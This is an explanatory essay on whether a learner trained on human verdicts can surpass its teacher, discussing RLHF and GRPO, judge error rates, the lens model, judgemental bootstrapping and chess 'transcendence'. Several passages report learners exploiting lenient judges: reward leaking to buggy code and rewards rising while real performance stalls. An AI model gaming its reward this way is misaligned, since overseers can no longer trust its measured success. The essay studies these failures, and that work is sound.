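# Can a Learner Trained on Human Verdicts Outperform Its Human Teacher?

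## What a verdict is, and what counts as beating the teacher

Developers of machine-learning systems often train models on people's judgements of their output. The model answers a question, classifies an image or writes some code, and a person marks the output right or wrong, scores it, or picks the better of two outputs. Training then makes outputs of the approved kind more likely. Chatbot developers use a version of this called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and older work on question answering, image labelling and games used the same method. The question is whether a model trained on a person's judgements can become more accurate than that person.

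The *teacher* is the person who judges, the *learner* is the model, and a *verdict* is the teacher's judgement of one of the learner's outputs. *Ground truth* is the correct answer, established independently of the teacher's verdicts. In many recent experiments a program or a second model replaces the person, and the results apply to people only to the extent that its mistakes resemble people's mistakes.

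### The loop

*Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016) gives a small, complete example. The learner answered questions about very short stories, such as where Mary is after a few sentences about people walking between rooms. The teacher asked a question, the learner answered, the teacher gave feedback, a training step updated the learner, and the updated learner answered more questions. In one version, the teacher was a script that held the correct answers. It rewarded only half of the learner's right answers, chosen at random, and none of the wrong ones. The learner started from random settings, and its accuracy on test questions was 74% after the first round of training, 87% after the second and 98% after the sixth. In training on a fixed dataset, by contrast, the learner's current behaviour doesn't affect what it trains on next.

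Two kinds of update are common. The simpler one retrains the learner on only the approved outputs, as if they were correct answers. Li and colleagues call this reward-based imitation, and it produced the figures above.

The alternative is reinforcement learning, which treats the verdict as a numerical reward, usually 1 for "right" and 0 for "wrong". In the classic REINFORCE algorithm, the update pushes the learner towards repeating its answer with a strength of r − b, where r is the reward and b is a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward. If b is 0.6, an approved answer gets a push of +0.4 and a rejected answer a push of −0.6. The learner therefore also learns from rejections, which reward-based imitation discards.

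Much current training of language models uses a variant called GRPO, in which the learner produces a group of answers to the same question and the judge scores each one. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Each answer's weight is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the judge scores two answers out of eight as 1 (approved) and the rest as 0 (rejected), the average is 0.25, so the approved answers get a weight of about +1.7 and the rejected ones about −0.6. If all eight receive the same verdict, every weight is zero and the learner learns nothing from that question.

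Both updates work on outputs that the learner already produces, so a verdict cannot reinforce a right answer that the learner never gives. When Li and colleagues updated the learner after each small batch, they found that reward-based imitation could get stuck on a subset of the possible answers unless the learner sometimes answered at random.

### Labels, demonstrations and outcomes

A *label* gives the correct answer, whatever the learner said. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, describe a case where the learner gets a verdict instead. The learner must assign an image to one of more than 10,000 categories. A human rater then sees the image with the learner's guess and says only whether the guess is correct. The learner finds out the true category only if it guesses it.

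In a *demonstration*, the teacher performs the task and the learner copies. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep TAMER* that copying typically caps the learner at the performance the demonstrator showed. They instead had people train a program to play a bowling video game by telling it how well it was doing. Copying also requires a teacher who can do the task, while a verdict requires only someone who can recognise good play. Whether the learner can outperform its teacher is therefore a more open question for verdicts than for demonstrations.

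The difference between a verdict and a *measured outcome* is easier to miss, because people can supply both. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) uses the example of a cake. An expert who reads the recipe and calls it good is giving a verdict, which is a prediction and can be wrong. Someone who eats the cake and says it was tasty is reporting an outcome, because the recipe has already had its effect. Exam results are outcomes for a program that teaches languages, as is resting heart rate for one that gives health advice. A learner trained on outcomes may well come to know things that no person knows, but that would not be evidence about learning from verdicts, so experiments that mix the two need careful reading.

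Real feedback also mixes verdicts with labels. In several of the tasks that Li and colleagues built, the scripted teacher followed "no" with the right answer, which turns the rejection into a label. They also ran a version in which crowdworkers acted as the teacher and wrote replies to the learner's answers. The crowdworkers could see the correct answers, and the experimenters computed the numerical rewards from those same answers. The experiment shows that a model can learn from human feedback, but not whether it can outperform its teacher, because a teacher who has the correct answers can't be outperformed.

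### What "wrong" tells the learner

On a yes/no question, a correct verdict gives the learner the same information as a label. If the learner answers "yes" and the teacher correctly says "wrong", the answer is "no".

With more than two options, "right" still identifies the answer, but "wrong" rules out only one of the K options and leaves K − 1 open. *Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017) proposes a labelling scheme with the same asymmetry, in which a crowdworker says whether an item belongs to a randomly chosen category. A "yes" gives the item's full label, while a "no" only rules out that category.

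The verdict "right" can convey much more information than the verdict "wrong". Information is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. For a learner with no idea which of ten options is correct, "right" conveys 3.3 bits and "wrong" conveys 0.15. With 10,000 options, the figures are 13.3 bits and about 0.00014. But a rejection conveys more when the learner was confident in the rejected option. If it had put 90% of its probability on one of the ten options, hearing that this option is wrong conveys 3.3 bits.

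Ishida and colleagues also tested learning from exclusions alone by training simple classifiers on images of handwritten digits, each labeled with one digit it did *not* show. A computer chose that digit at random, with no human judgment involved. Accuracy fell from about 95% with three possible digits to about 57% with all ten. Some of this drop would occur with ordinary labels too, because ten digits are harder to tell apart than three, but each exclusion was also much less informative when there were ten.

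Theory suggests that this scarcity of information mainly slows learning rather than limiting how good the learner can get. Ishida and colleagues prove that, with enough exclusions, their method approaches the best classifier of the kind being trained. *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (Daniely and Halbertal, 2013) compares a learner that receives true labels with one that receives only "correct" or "incorrect". When some rule available to the learner fits the data perfectly, the error rate without labels is at most 8·K·log K times the rate with them, where K is the number of options. This bound grows only a little faster than K. Erez and colleagues show that the gap can vanish in the long run if the learner is choosing among a moderate number of candidate rules.

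These results assume that the feedback matches the correct label, so they leave open whether a learner can outperform its teacher. Erez and colleagues in effect state this assumption when they treat the human rater as part of the environment, so that whatever the rater accepts counts as correct. A learner that does well by this measure has learned to satisfy the rater, but whether it has also learned the correct labels depends on how the rater errs.

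### Answering and judging

A teacher has an *answer accuracy*, the share of questions that the teacher gets right when answering unaided. The teacher's reliability as a judge is a separate matter, and it takes two numbers to describe:

- the *true positive rate* (TPR), the share of right outputs that the teacher approves;
- the *false positive rate* (FPR), the share of wrong outputs that the teacher approves.

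*Youden's index* is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, J = TPR − FPR. The statistician W. J. Youden proposed it in 1950 for medical tests. A perfect judge has J = 1. A judge who approves right and wrong outputs equally often has J = 0, and the verdicts carry no information. If J is negative, the judge approves wrong outputs more often than right ones and misleads the learner. In the model of Rad and colleagues, the sign of J determines whether training improves the learner or ruins it.

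The running example is a teacher who answers 60% of questions correctly, approves 90% of right outputs and approves 20% of wrong ones, so J = 0.7. The definitions do not require any relation between the 60% and the other two figures. Someone who cannot solve an equation may still be able to check a proposed solution by substituting it.

The table shows what the example teacher does with 100 outputs from learners of differing accuracy, supposing that the two rates stay fixed.

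| Right outputs among 100 | Right and approved | Wrong and approved | Correct verdicts | Share of approved outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27 | 14 | 83 | 66% |
| 60 | 54 | 8 | 86 | 87% |
| 90 | 81 | 2 | 89 | 98% |

In the middle row, the learner's answers are exactly as accurate as the teacher's own, but 87% of the outputs the teacher approves are correct. Retraining on those outputs gives the learner better material than the teacher could have written unaided. This is the basic reason to think the learner might be able to outperform the teacher. It isn't proof, because the approved outputs probably come disproportionately from questions the learner already handles well, and more practice on those may do little to improve its answers to the rest.

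The share of correct verdicts is a poor measure of a judge because, unlike J, it depends on how often the learner is right. A judge who approves everything has J = 0, but would be correct about the learner in the bottom row 90% of the time, slightly more often than the example teacher. The scripted teacher of Li and colleagues had a J of 0.5, and its learner still reached 98%. That teacher withheld half of the rewards the learner had earned (TPR = 0.5) and never approved a wrong answer (FPR = 0).

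Approval is no substitute for ground truth either. The example teacher would approve 62% of the outputs of a learner that is right 60% of the time, and only 90% of the outputs of a learner that is never wrong. An approval rate of 95% would therefore be suspicious, because it could only mean that the rates at which the teacher approves right and wrong answers had changed. The teacher might have become better at recognising right answers, or the learner might have drifted towards the sort of wrong answer that the teacher lets through. Rad and colleagues' model allows these rates to change as learner and judge develop together.

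### Three standards

"More accurate than the teacher" can mean at least three things.

The lowest standard is usually the accuracy of the teacher's unaided answers, which is 60% in the example. The learner beats it by getting more than 60% of the same questions right, measured against ground truth.

A higher bar is the teacher's accuracy as a judge, meaning the share of its verdicts that are correct. For the example teacher, this rises slowly as the learner improves, and the teacher's two rates imply that the learner overtakes it at 8/9, or about 89%. Beyond that point, someone who accepted every output without looking would be correct more often than the teacher. The teacher's verdicts are still useful, because an output it rejects is much more likely to be wrong than an average one. When the learner is right 90% of the time, the teacher rejects 17 outputs in every 100, and 8 of those 17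 (about 47%) are wrong, compared with 10% of all outputs.

Another standard is the best that a group of specialists can do when they have time to look things up, run the code, argue with each other and come back the next day. A claim that a learner has exceeded human ability should be judged against this standard, which may be far above what any single teacher achieves in the minute or so that a verdict takes. Suppose that such a panel would answer 95% of the example questions correctly. A learner at 75% would then be well above the teacher's unaided answers, but still below both the teacher's verdicts and the panel.

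Experimenters do not always measure even the lowest of these standards, but Warnell and colleagues did. Each of their nine human trainers played two games before training the program, so every learner could be compared with its own teacher. They also compared the learners with a professional game tester's score from earlier work. The game's points served as ground truth. A professional tester is a harder standard than a novice trainer, but is still one person rather than a panel. Unless another standard is given, "beyond the teacher" means more accurate than the teacher's unaided answers.

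### Random and consistent error

Two teachers with the same true and false positive rates can be very different to learn from, because the rates do not show whether a teacher would repeat a mistake.

A *random error* is a mistaken verdict that would often come out differently if the teacher judged the same output again, such as when a tired rater presses the wrong button. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) simulates such errors with a program that approves each wrong answer with probability 0.1 and rejects each right answer with probability 0.2. The program's J is 0.7, the same as the example teacher's, but it rejects right answers more often and approves wrong ones less often.

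A *consistent error* recurs on the same kind of output. A teacher who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will approve "Sydney" and reject "Canberra" both today and next week. Background knowledge can also bias human judgements more subtly. *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* (2017) notes that when annotators name a category that an item does *not* belong to, they sometimes draw on their own experience as well as on the item, which biases which category they choose.

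Having the teacher judge the same output several times separates random mistakes from consistent ones. If all of the example teacher's mistakes were random and independent, taking the majority of three verdicts on each output would raise the true positive rate from 90% to 97% and cut the false positive rate from 20% to 10%, raising J from 0.70 to 0.87. Five verdicts would raise it to 0.93. If all the mistakes were consistent, J would stay at 0.70 no matter how many verdicts the teacher gave.

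Consistent errors also make an average misleading. The example teacher's 20% false positive rate could mean that the teacher has a one-in-five chance of approving any given wrong output. It could also mean that the teacher approves every wrong output on some questions, which account for a fifth of all wrong outputs, and none on the rest. If the teacher still approves 90% of right outputs on the first set of questions, J there is 0.9 − 1, or −0.1. The teacher then approves wrong outputs more often than right ones on those questions, even though J is well above zero overall. A set of questions where this happens is called a *blind spot*.

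Machine judges show a similar pattern. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines learners that are rewarded when the code they write passes automatic tests. The tests were too lenient, but on average they separated right from wrong, and wrong solutions did not increase overall during training. Even so, close to half of the reward that leaked through the tests went to code with real bugs, and the bugs were concentrated in tasks that could be identified in advance.

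## The argument that human judgement sets a ceiling

Silver and Sutton argue that training on verdicts limits how good a model can become. They call these verdicts "prejudgement", because an expert decides whether an action is good, or picks the best of several, before anyone has seen what it leads to. Relying on prejudgement, they write, "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", since the agent won't discover a better strategy if the rater fails to appreciate it. Later in the paper they drop the "usually" and write that agents trained on human feedback "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". This claim is much stronger, because a rater would recognise plenty of currently unknown strategies as good on first seeing them.

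Silver and Sutton propose taking rewards from consequences in the world instead of from human judgement. A program that designs materials, for example, could be rewarded according to measured tensile strength. They cite AlphaZero, which discovered new strategies in chess and Go, and AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that won a medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. These programs show how far a learner can get without human verdicts. Silver and Sutton add that AlphaProof eclipsed "human-centric" approaches, meaning models trained on human text, examples and preferences. But those models differed from AlphaProof in much more than the source of their rewards, so the comparison is only weak evidence that verdicts impose a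 ceiling.

There is also a historical argument for the ceiling. A model trained on expert answers from 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and one trained on answers from 300 years ago in Newtonian terms. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments. This is a good reason to want new evidence, but people still had to judge which theory the experiments supported. The history is therefore better evidence of a limit on people who judge without seeing consequences than of a limit on human judgement in general.

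### The argument in premises

A general version of the argument has three premises:

1. The learner finds out which answers are right only through verdicts.
2. Enough training brings the learner to the answers that the verdicts favour.
3. The verdicts favour the right answer on no more questions than the teacher would answer correctly.

The learner therefore cannot become more accurate than the teacher. Here, the answer the verdicts "favour" is the one the teacher is most likely to approve.

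The argument is valid. Suppose the example teacher would answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The verdicts favour the right answer on at most 60. A fully trained learner always gives the favoured answer, so it is right on at most 60. The premise that verdicts are the only source of information rules out the learner getting right answers from elsewhere, which matters if it has not finished training or faces questions nobody has judged.

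That premise is false if the learner has knowledge before it receives any verdicts, as language models do from the text they were trained on, or if it can test its output. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) formally analyses the second case for a model that revises its work without further training. However long the model reasons, it cannot recover more information about the correct result than is already contained in the task and what it has learned. But if it runs its code and a test fails, the failure can add information because it depends on something outside the model.

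A human verdict gives the learner information from outside itself, but only about what the teacher has noticed. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) models human feedback as a chain U → H → Y, where U is what people truly want, H is an intermediate stage inside the person and Y is the feedback that the learner sees. Asking again can't recover information lost between U and H, because it only produces another Y from the same H. It can help when information is lost between H and Y, as when someone presses the wrong button.

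The premise that training leads to the answers the teacher favours can fail by design. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual objective for GRPO, which subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model. If the reference is the learner as it was before training, the penalty keeps the learner closer to its starting point than training for approval alone would. The learner may then keep a right answer that the teacher slightly disfavours. Training can also fall short because the learner never produces the favoured answer, but this will often leave it worse than the teacher.

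Experiments suggest that learners often, but not always, follow their feedback when it differs from the truth. *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback-truth gap* (2026) measured how much better learners matched their feedback than the truth. The machine-learning part covered 90 combinations of six kinds of model, five datasets and three levels of noise. The gap grew with the noise, but it was close to zero in 15 of the 90 combinations. It vanished under strong regularisation, which stops a model from fitting every detail of its training data. These models learned from faulty labels rather than a person's verdicts. In a separate group of 292 people who learned from rewards that did not always match the better option, 23 showed almost no gap.

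The most doubtful premise is that verdicts are no better than the teacher's own answers. People can often recognise an answer that they could not have produced, and random mistakes tend to cancel over many verdicts. If the example teacher approved 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones on every question, the verdicts would favour the right answer on every question, not just the 60% that the teacher can answer. The premise would be true of a teacher who always arrived at the same answer to a question and approved only outputs that matched it.

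### A weaker ceiling

Silver and Sutton's remark about strategies that the rater doesn't appreciate supports the more modest conclusion that a learner cannot learn to prefer an answer the teacher would always reject. This holds however well the teacher answers questions, and it follows fairly directly from how training works. Retraining on approved outputs leaves out the rejected answer, and REINFORCE and GRPO never give it positive weight.

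*NL-PAC* (2026) proves a related limit for learners whose supervisor is a language model working from a written specification. Suppose two candidate rules disagree on a share D of cases, and the supervisor would give the same labels whichever rule was correct. The learner then gets the same data either way. Wherever the rules disagree, the learner's answer conflicts with at least one of them, so its error rates against the two rules add up to at least D, and the larger is at least D/2. Picking a rule by coin toss gives an expected error of exactly D/2 against each. If D is 10%, no learner can guarantee an expected error below 5%.

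The teacher who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia creates this problem, because he or she would give the same verdicts if Sydney really were the capital. The size of the limit depends on which possibilities a teacher can tell apart, not on how many questions the teacher could answer. The theorem therefore supports the weaker ceiling but not the stronger one. It is also a worst-case result, so a learner with other evidence about Australia may still conclude that the capital is Canberra.

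The weaker ceiling applies only to answers that the teacher judges. A learner might learn a general rule from verdicts on easy questions and apply it to a hard one that the teacher never sees. It could then give a right answer that the teacher would have rejected.

### Two chess moves

Suppose that a club player trains a chess program by approving or rejecting its moves. In one position the best move is a queen sacrifice that the player would never have found. The program tries it 1% of the time and otherwise plays a routine move. When the player sees the sacrifice, they follow the line through and usually realise that it wins, so they approve it 90% of the time, compared with 45% for the routine move. If the program retrains on the approved moves and reproduces their proportions, the odds of a sacrifice start at 1:99 and double every round. After seven rounds the program plays it 56% of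 the time. The strong argument is wrong about this position, because the program has learned a move that its teacher could not have supplied, but the weaker claim is unaffected.

Now suppose the sacrifice pays off only 20 moves later, which is further than the player can calculate, and the player always rejects it. It disappears from the training data after the first round and the program never learns it, as both versions of the argument predict. A good answer that the teacher sometimes approves still loses out if the teacher approves a rival more often. If the player approved the sacrifice 5% of the time and the routine move 45%, the odds of a sacrifice would fall by a factor of nine each round.

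In this second case, a reward based on outcomes would favour the queen sacrifice if the program played its games to the end and won more of them after making it, whether or not the player understood the move. Silver and Sutton's proposal is most convincing here.

Whether a judge recognises a good move also depends on the conditions. With an hour and a board to try out variations, the same player might see the point of the sacrifice. But more time doesn't always help. *Interaction Scaling* gives the example of a model that judges work from a cropped screenshot and so cannot credit an improvement outside the crop. Only experiments can show how often real verdicts resemble each case.

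### Who chooses the outcome?

One reply to Silver and Sutton is that outcome-based rewards need human judgement too, because a person has to decide what to measure. Their own proposal includes this step. A user might ask to get fitter, and a neural network would turn the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user could then report how satisfied they were, and the system would adjust the reward.

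I don't think this reply restores the ceiling, because choosing a measure usually takes less knowledge than judging an action.

Someone who knows only the rules of chess can set the goal of winning for a program that plays far better than they do. But whether a higher score is worth having depends partly on the measure. A program rewarded for the number of steps its user takes might recommend a long walk on an injured ankle. This problem arises even in formal mathematics, where, as Yang and colleagues point out, a proof checker's approval does not show that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

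Silver and Sutton expect user feedback to correct such mismatches over time, but concede that this isn't guaranteed. Steven Byrnes, in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), strongly disputes their suggestion that they know even roughly how to make such systems follow human wishes. That dispute is about the systems' goals, and a learner could pursue the wrong goal while predicting what achieves it more accurately than any person.

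### How much human supervision remains

Yang and colleagues order training methods by how much people must keep providing while the model learns.

| Level | What people keep providing | What the training process provides |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | An answer, preference or judgement for each training item | At most, automatic scoring against those targets |
| L1 | The criteria for judging | A reusable judge that applies them to many outputs |
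| L2 | Tasks and environments | Rewards from the model's confidence, agreement among its answers, stored references or outcomes |
| L3 | Broad goals, constraints and starting conditions | New tasks and environments as well |
| L4 | Intent, safety constraints and independent oversight | Rewards, tasks and environments that all adapt along with the learner |

A person who judges every output provides L0 supervision. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually combines L0 and L1, because people compare some outputs and a model trained on their comparisons scores the rest. L4 is still an ideal, and the systems that come closest to it keep some fixed external part, such as the rules of a game.

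A higher level means less continued human work, but it doesn't imply a more accurate learner. L2 in particular combines signals with very different implications for the ceiling. A failed test or a lost game can give the learner information that neither it nor its teacher had, but the learner's confidence in its own answer and agreement among its answers cannot. Some methods use agreement by asking the learner the same question many times and rewarding the most common answer. If the learner gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, this reinforces the wrong one. Yang and colleagues report that such training can raise accuracy at first and then collapse.

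Yang and colleagues warn that a learner and a judge that adapt to each other can drift together, so that the reward keeps rising while performance on outside tests stalls or declines. In SPELL, for example, a machine judge that learned only from majority votes among its own verdicts could accumulate errors until it approved every output. SPELL limits this by checking changes to the judge on questions where a fixed rule can determine the answer. In other experiments they cite, learners that generated their own supervision improved, but then levelled off below learners with reliable outside supervision.

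Their remedy is to keep some checks outside the training loop, such as programs that run the learner's code, a frozen judge from an unrelated family of models, or occasional audits by experts. An audit would quickly expose a judge that approves everything. But an expert who cannot see the point of the queen sacrifice will also reject it in an audit, and only playing out the game would show that the expert was wrong.

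## Why a model of a judge can be more accurate than the judge

Long before anyone trained language models on human feedback, psychologists noticed that a simple formula fitted to a person's judgements is often more accurate than the person. They call this technique *judgemental bootstrapping*, which is unrelated to the statistical resampling method called bootstrapping.

Suppose a doctor estimates 100 patients' risk of heart disease from their age, blood pressure and cholesterol. A statistician then finds the weights on those three numbers that best reproduce the doctor's estimates, and the formula makes all later estimates. The statistician never uses data on who actually had heart disease, so any advantage the formula has over the doctor must come from what it leaves out of the doctor's judgment.

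*Improving out-of-population prediction* (Hardy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) credits Yntema and Torgerson with first proposing, in 1961, that a model of a judge be used in place of the judge. Lewis Goldberg argued in "Man versus model of man" (1970) that this could improve clinical judgements. A year later, Robyn Dawes published a study of graduate admissions. A committee had rated 111 applicants using four pieces of information, and the faculty later rated how well the students did. According to *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), a formula that imitated the committee had a correlation with the faculty's ratings 0.06 higher than the committee's own.

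### The lens model equation

The *lens model*, which comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, explains when this works. The judge and the world are both connected to a set of *cues*, such as blood pressure and cholesterol. One linear formula predicts the judge's estimates from the cues, and another predicts the truth from the same cues. The lens model equation then breaks down the judge's accuracy:

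r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

Every symbol is a correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

- r_a is the judge's *achievement*, the correlation between the judgements and the truth.
- R_e is the *predictability* of the environment, the correlation between the truth and the best linear formula for predicting it.
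- R_s is the judge's *consistency*, the correlation between the judgements and the formula fitted to them.
- G is *matching*, the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high when the judge gives the cues roughly the weights they deserve.
- C is the correlation between the two sets of *residuals*, which are the parts of the judgements and of the truth that the formulas fail to predict.

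The formula fitted to the judge has a correlation of G·R_e with the truth. The equation gives this value when R_s = 1, which holds here because a formula predicts its own output with no residuals. The gain in correlation from replacing the judge with the formula is therefore G·R_e − r_a.

Suppose the doctor has G = 0.9 and R_s = 0.75, with R_e = 0.8 and C = 0. The doctor's achievement is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.54, while the formula's is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The doctor has a good policy but applies it inconsistently, perhaps because of tiredness or the memory of the previous patient, while the formula applies the same policy every time.

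Now suppose C = 0.5. The second term adds 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.66, or about 0.20, which raises the doctor's achievement to about 0.74. The formula's achievement stays at 0.72, so the doctor is more accurate. With the other values unchanged, the two are equally accurate when C is about 0.45.

C reverses the result because not every departure from the formula is a mistake. The doctor might notice that a patient is short of breath, which isn't among the three cues. Or the doctor might know that high cholesterol matters more in combination with something else, which a simple weighted sum can't express. Such departures are related to the truth and make C positive, but the formula discards them along with the unrelated departures caused by tiredness.

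The formula also keeps the judge's consistent errors. In the example, the best linear formula for the same cues would reach 0.80, and the fitted formula is less accurate because it copies the doctor's slightly wrong weights. If G were negative, meaning that the doctor's policy tended to rate riskier patients as safer, a perfectly consistent version of the doctor would be less accurate than the doctor. Overestimating everyone's risk by 20 percentage points wouldn't change the doctor's r_a, but the formula would reproduce the overestimate.

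### How large the gain is in practice

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, working paper 2007, journal article 2008) combines results from 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. The average correlation with the truth was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for formulas fitted to their judgements. The judges' consistency averaged 0.80, and C, which measures knowledge that the formulas missed, averaged only 0.05. The judges therefore usually lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained from that knowledge.

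The gain was much smaller for experts:

| Judges | Tasks | Consistency (R_s) | C | Average gain from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 200 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Some training | 29 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Experts | 27 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

Experts were about as consistent as novices, but their departures from their own formulas contained more real information. The experts mostly worked on different tasks from the novices, though, so this difference may not be due to expertise. In many laboratory experiments, the researchers generated the right answers from the cues they showed, so judges had no other useful information to find. The gain from replacing judges with their formulas was 0.10 in the laboratory and 0.06 in the field. It was about twice as large when researchers gave judges the cue values as when judges had to work them out. Karelaia and Hogarth add that a proper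 test would apply each formula to new cases rather than the ones used to fit it.

Kaufmann and Wittmann analyzed only tasks that resembled real decisions and left out studies in which the judges received feedback. Across 35 studies and 52 tasks, the formulas' average gain over the judges was 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13). By their count, the formula did better on 42 tasks, although several of those gains round to zero. The results varied a lot. Formulas were more accurate than the students they modeled, by 0.16 to 0.24, at estimating marathon times from short profiles of the runners, but less accurate than the clinicians and students they modeled, by 0.14 to 0.19, at estimating people's IQs from Rorschach inkblot tests.

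The average gain was 0.08 when the right answer was an objective outcome, such as a stock price or a violent act, and 0.07 when it was a test score. It was 0.03 when the right answer was someone else's judgement, but that average comes from only four tasks, and its confidence interval runs from −0.19 to 0.25. Since there was also a gain for objective outcomes, it doesn't seem to come merely from agreeing with other people's opinions.

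The evidence conflicts on whether models improve more on novices or on experts. Kaufmann and Wittmann's main analysis gives a gain of 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, consistent with Karelaia and Hogarth's results. In a second analysis, of 44 of the tasks, they corrected for measurement error and other distortions. The average gain rose to 0.23, and experts now gained more than novices (0.22 against 0.17). The correction can't fully explain this reversal, because experts also gained more than novices on those tasks when Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected only for sampling error. Only one study in their collection compared experts and novices on the same tasks. It had two experts and two novices forecast the weather, and the formulas did no better or worse than the forecasters.

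The two meta-analyses share many of the same studies, so their agreement about the overall gain is weaker confirmation than it looks. Hardy and colleagues ran a newer, preregistered experiment, fixing their analysis before they collected the data. They asked 1,440 online participants in the United States to estimate the average high temperature for each month in three cities. One city was in the US, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern hemisphere. The participants weren't experts and got no feedback. For each person and city, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the 12 estimates and compared it with the real temperatures.

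Unaided participants were wrong by 16.1°F on average, and the curves reduced this by 0.75°F. Another group could look at the temperatures of a US city of their choice before answering. Their average error was 12.7°F, and the curves reduced it by 0.63°F. Both reductions are about 5%, while seeing another city's temperatures cut the error by about 21%. Bootstrapping helped most for cities in the southern hemisphere and had no clear effect for those in the US. Even so, a smooth curve can't correct someone's belief that July is hot in Sydney, because it only removes irregularities from that person's estimates.

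### A chess program that outplays its sources

A neural network can do something similar with the answers of many people. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use the title word for a model that outperforms the best of the experts who produced its training data. They trained networks on written records of human games from Lichess, a free chess website. The networks learned to continue the text of a game one character at a time, without the rules or a picture of the board. One network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500.

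The 1000 and 1300 networks both reached a rating of about 1500, although a later passage of the paper puts the 1000 network nearer 1450. The 1500 network did not surpass the players it learned from. The researchers based each rating on 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings. The networks never played the people whose games they had learned from, so the comparison depends on the ratings being accurate.

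The results depended on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how a network chooses among moves. At a temperature of 1, it picks each move about as often as the players in its data would. As the temperature approaches zero, it almost always picks the most likely move. The two successful networks reached their best ratings at a temperature of 0.001.

Suppose three players face the same position, which has one good move. Each player finds it 40% of the time and otherwise plays a favourite blunder, which is different for each player. In their combined games, the good move appears 40% of the time and each blunder 20%. A network that copies these proportions also plays the good move 40% of the time, no better than the players. At a temperature near zero, it always plays the good move. But if all three players had the same favourite blunder, it would make up 60% of the data, and the low-temperature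 network would play it every time.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model needs a low temperature to outperform the best player in their setting, where every player is equally represented in every position. A perfect copy at a temperature of 1 performs as well as the players do on average, which can't be better than the best player. They also prove that one player can be enough if the player's mistakes are random. If someone usually plays the best move and otherwise picks a move at random, the best move is the most common one. The low-temperature copy improves on the player for the same reason that the formula improved on the inconsistent doctor.

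In the 1000 network's games against Stockfish, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average estimated chance of winning after a move from 37.8% to 40.0%. Most of the gain came from a few positions where the difference was much larger. This fits the idea that weaker players often play reasonably until they make one serious mistake, and that different players make different mistakes.

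That would also explain why the 1500 network failed to outperform the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues measured how much players' choice of move varied in common positions. It varied most in the data from players rated up to 1000 and least in the data from players rated up to 1500. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but that this isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one.

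Three networks are not much evidence for this, especially since the players' skill changed along with their variety. A simulation in the same paper tests the idea more directly. Five artificial experts labelled data, each using a different distorted version of the correct rule, and the researchers varied the amount of distortion. The trained model outperformed the best expert when the experts differed a lot and the temperature was low.

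### Denoising, selection and generalisation

Cancelling out mistakes isn't the only way for a model to outperform its sources. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three routes:

- *Skill denoising* removes mistakes that differ from one expert to another, as in the chess example.
- *Skill selection* takes each answer mainly from the people who know the subject.
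- *Skill generalisation* combines what different people know to answer questions that none of them could answer alone.

They tested all three by training language models on text from simulated experts. The experts wrote about a fictional world of people, places and other things, so the models could not already know the facts.

In the denoising experiments, each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the trained model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. The false beliefs were independent, so experts rarely shared the same one. Real people often share misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues point out, and a majority vote would preserve those.

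Selection can work even when many people share a misconception, if those who know better write more about the subject. Suppose that a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test split equally between the two fields, each would score 60%. If each writes 90% of the training text in their own field, a model that copies the text in proportion would score 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%. The model doesn't need a low temperature to outperform them, because most of the text in each field comes from the expert in that field. If both wrote equally often about both fields, the model would score 60%, the same as each expert.

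Abreu and colleagues prove a general version of this for two experts, *a* and *b*, and a model that copies the mixture of their answers. The model can outperform both experts only if the better expert on a question tends to supply more of the training answers to it. Formally, let r_a(x) and r_b(x) now stand for how well each expert answers question x, and g_a(x) and g_b(x) for the share of the training answers to x that each supplies. The average of (r_a − r_b)·(g_a − g_b) over the test questions must be positive. In the experiments, the model's accuracy rose as the simulated experts kept more closely to what they knew. With enough experts, it was nearly perfect even when each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

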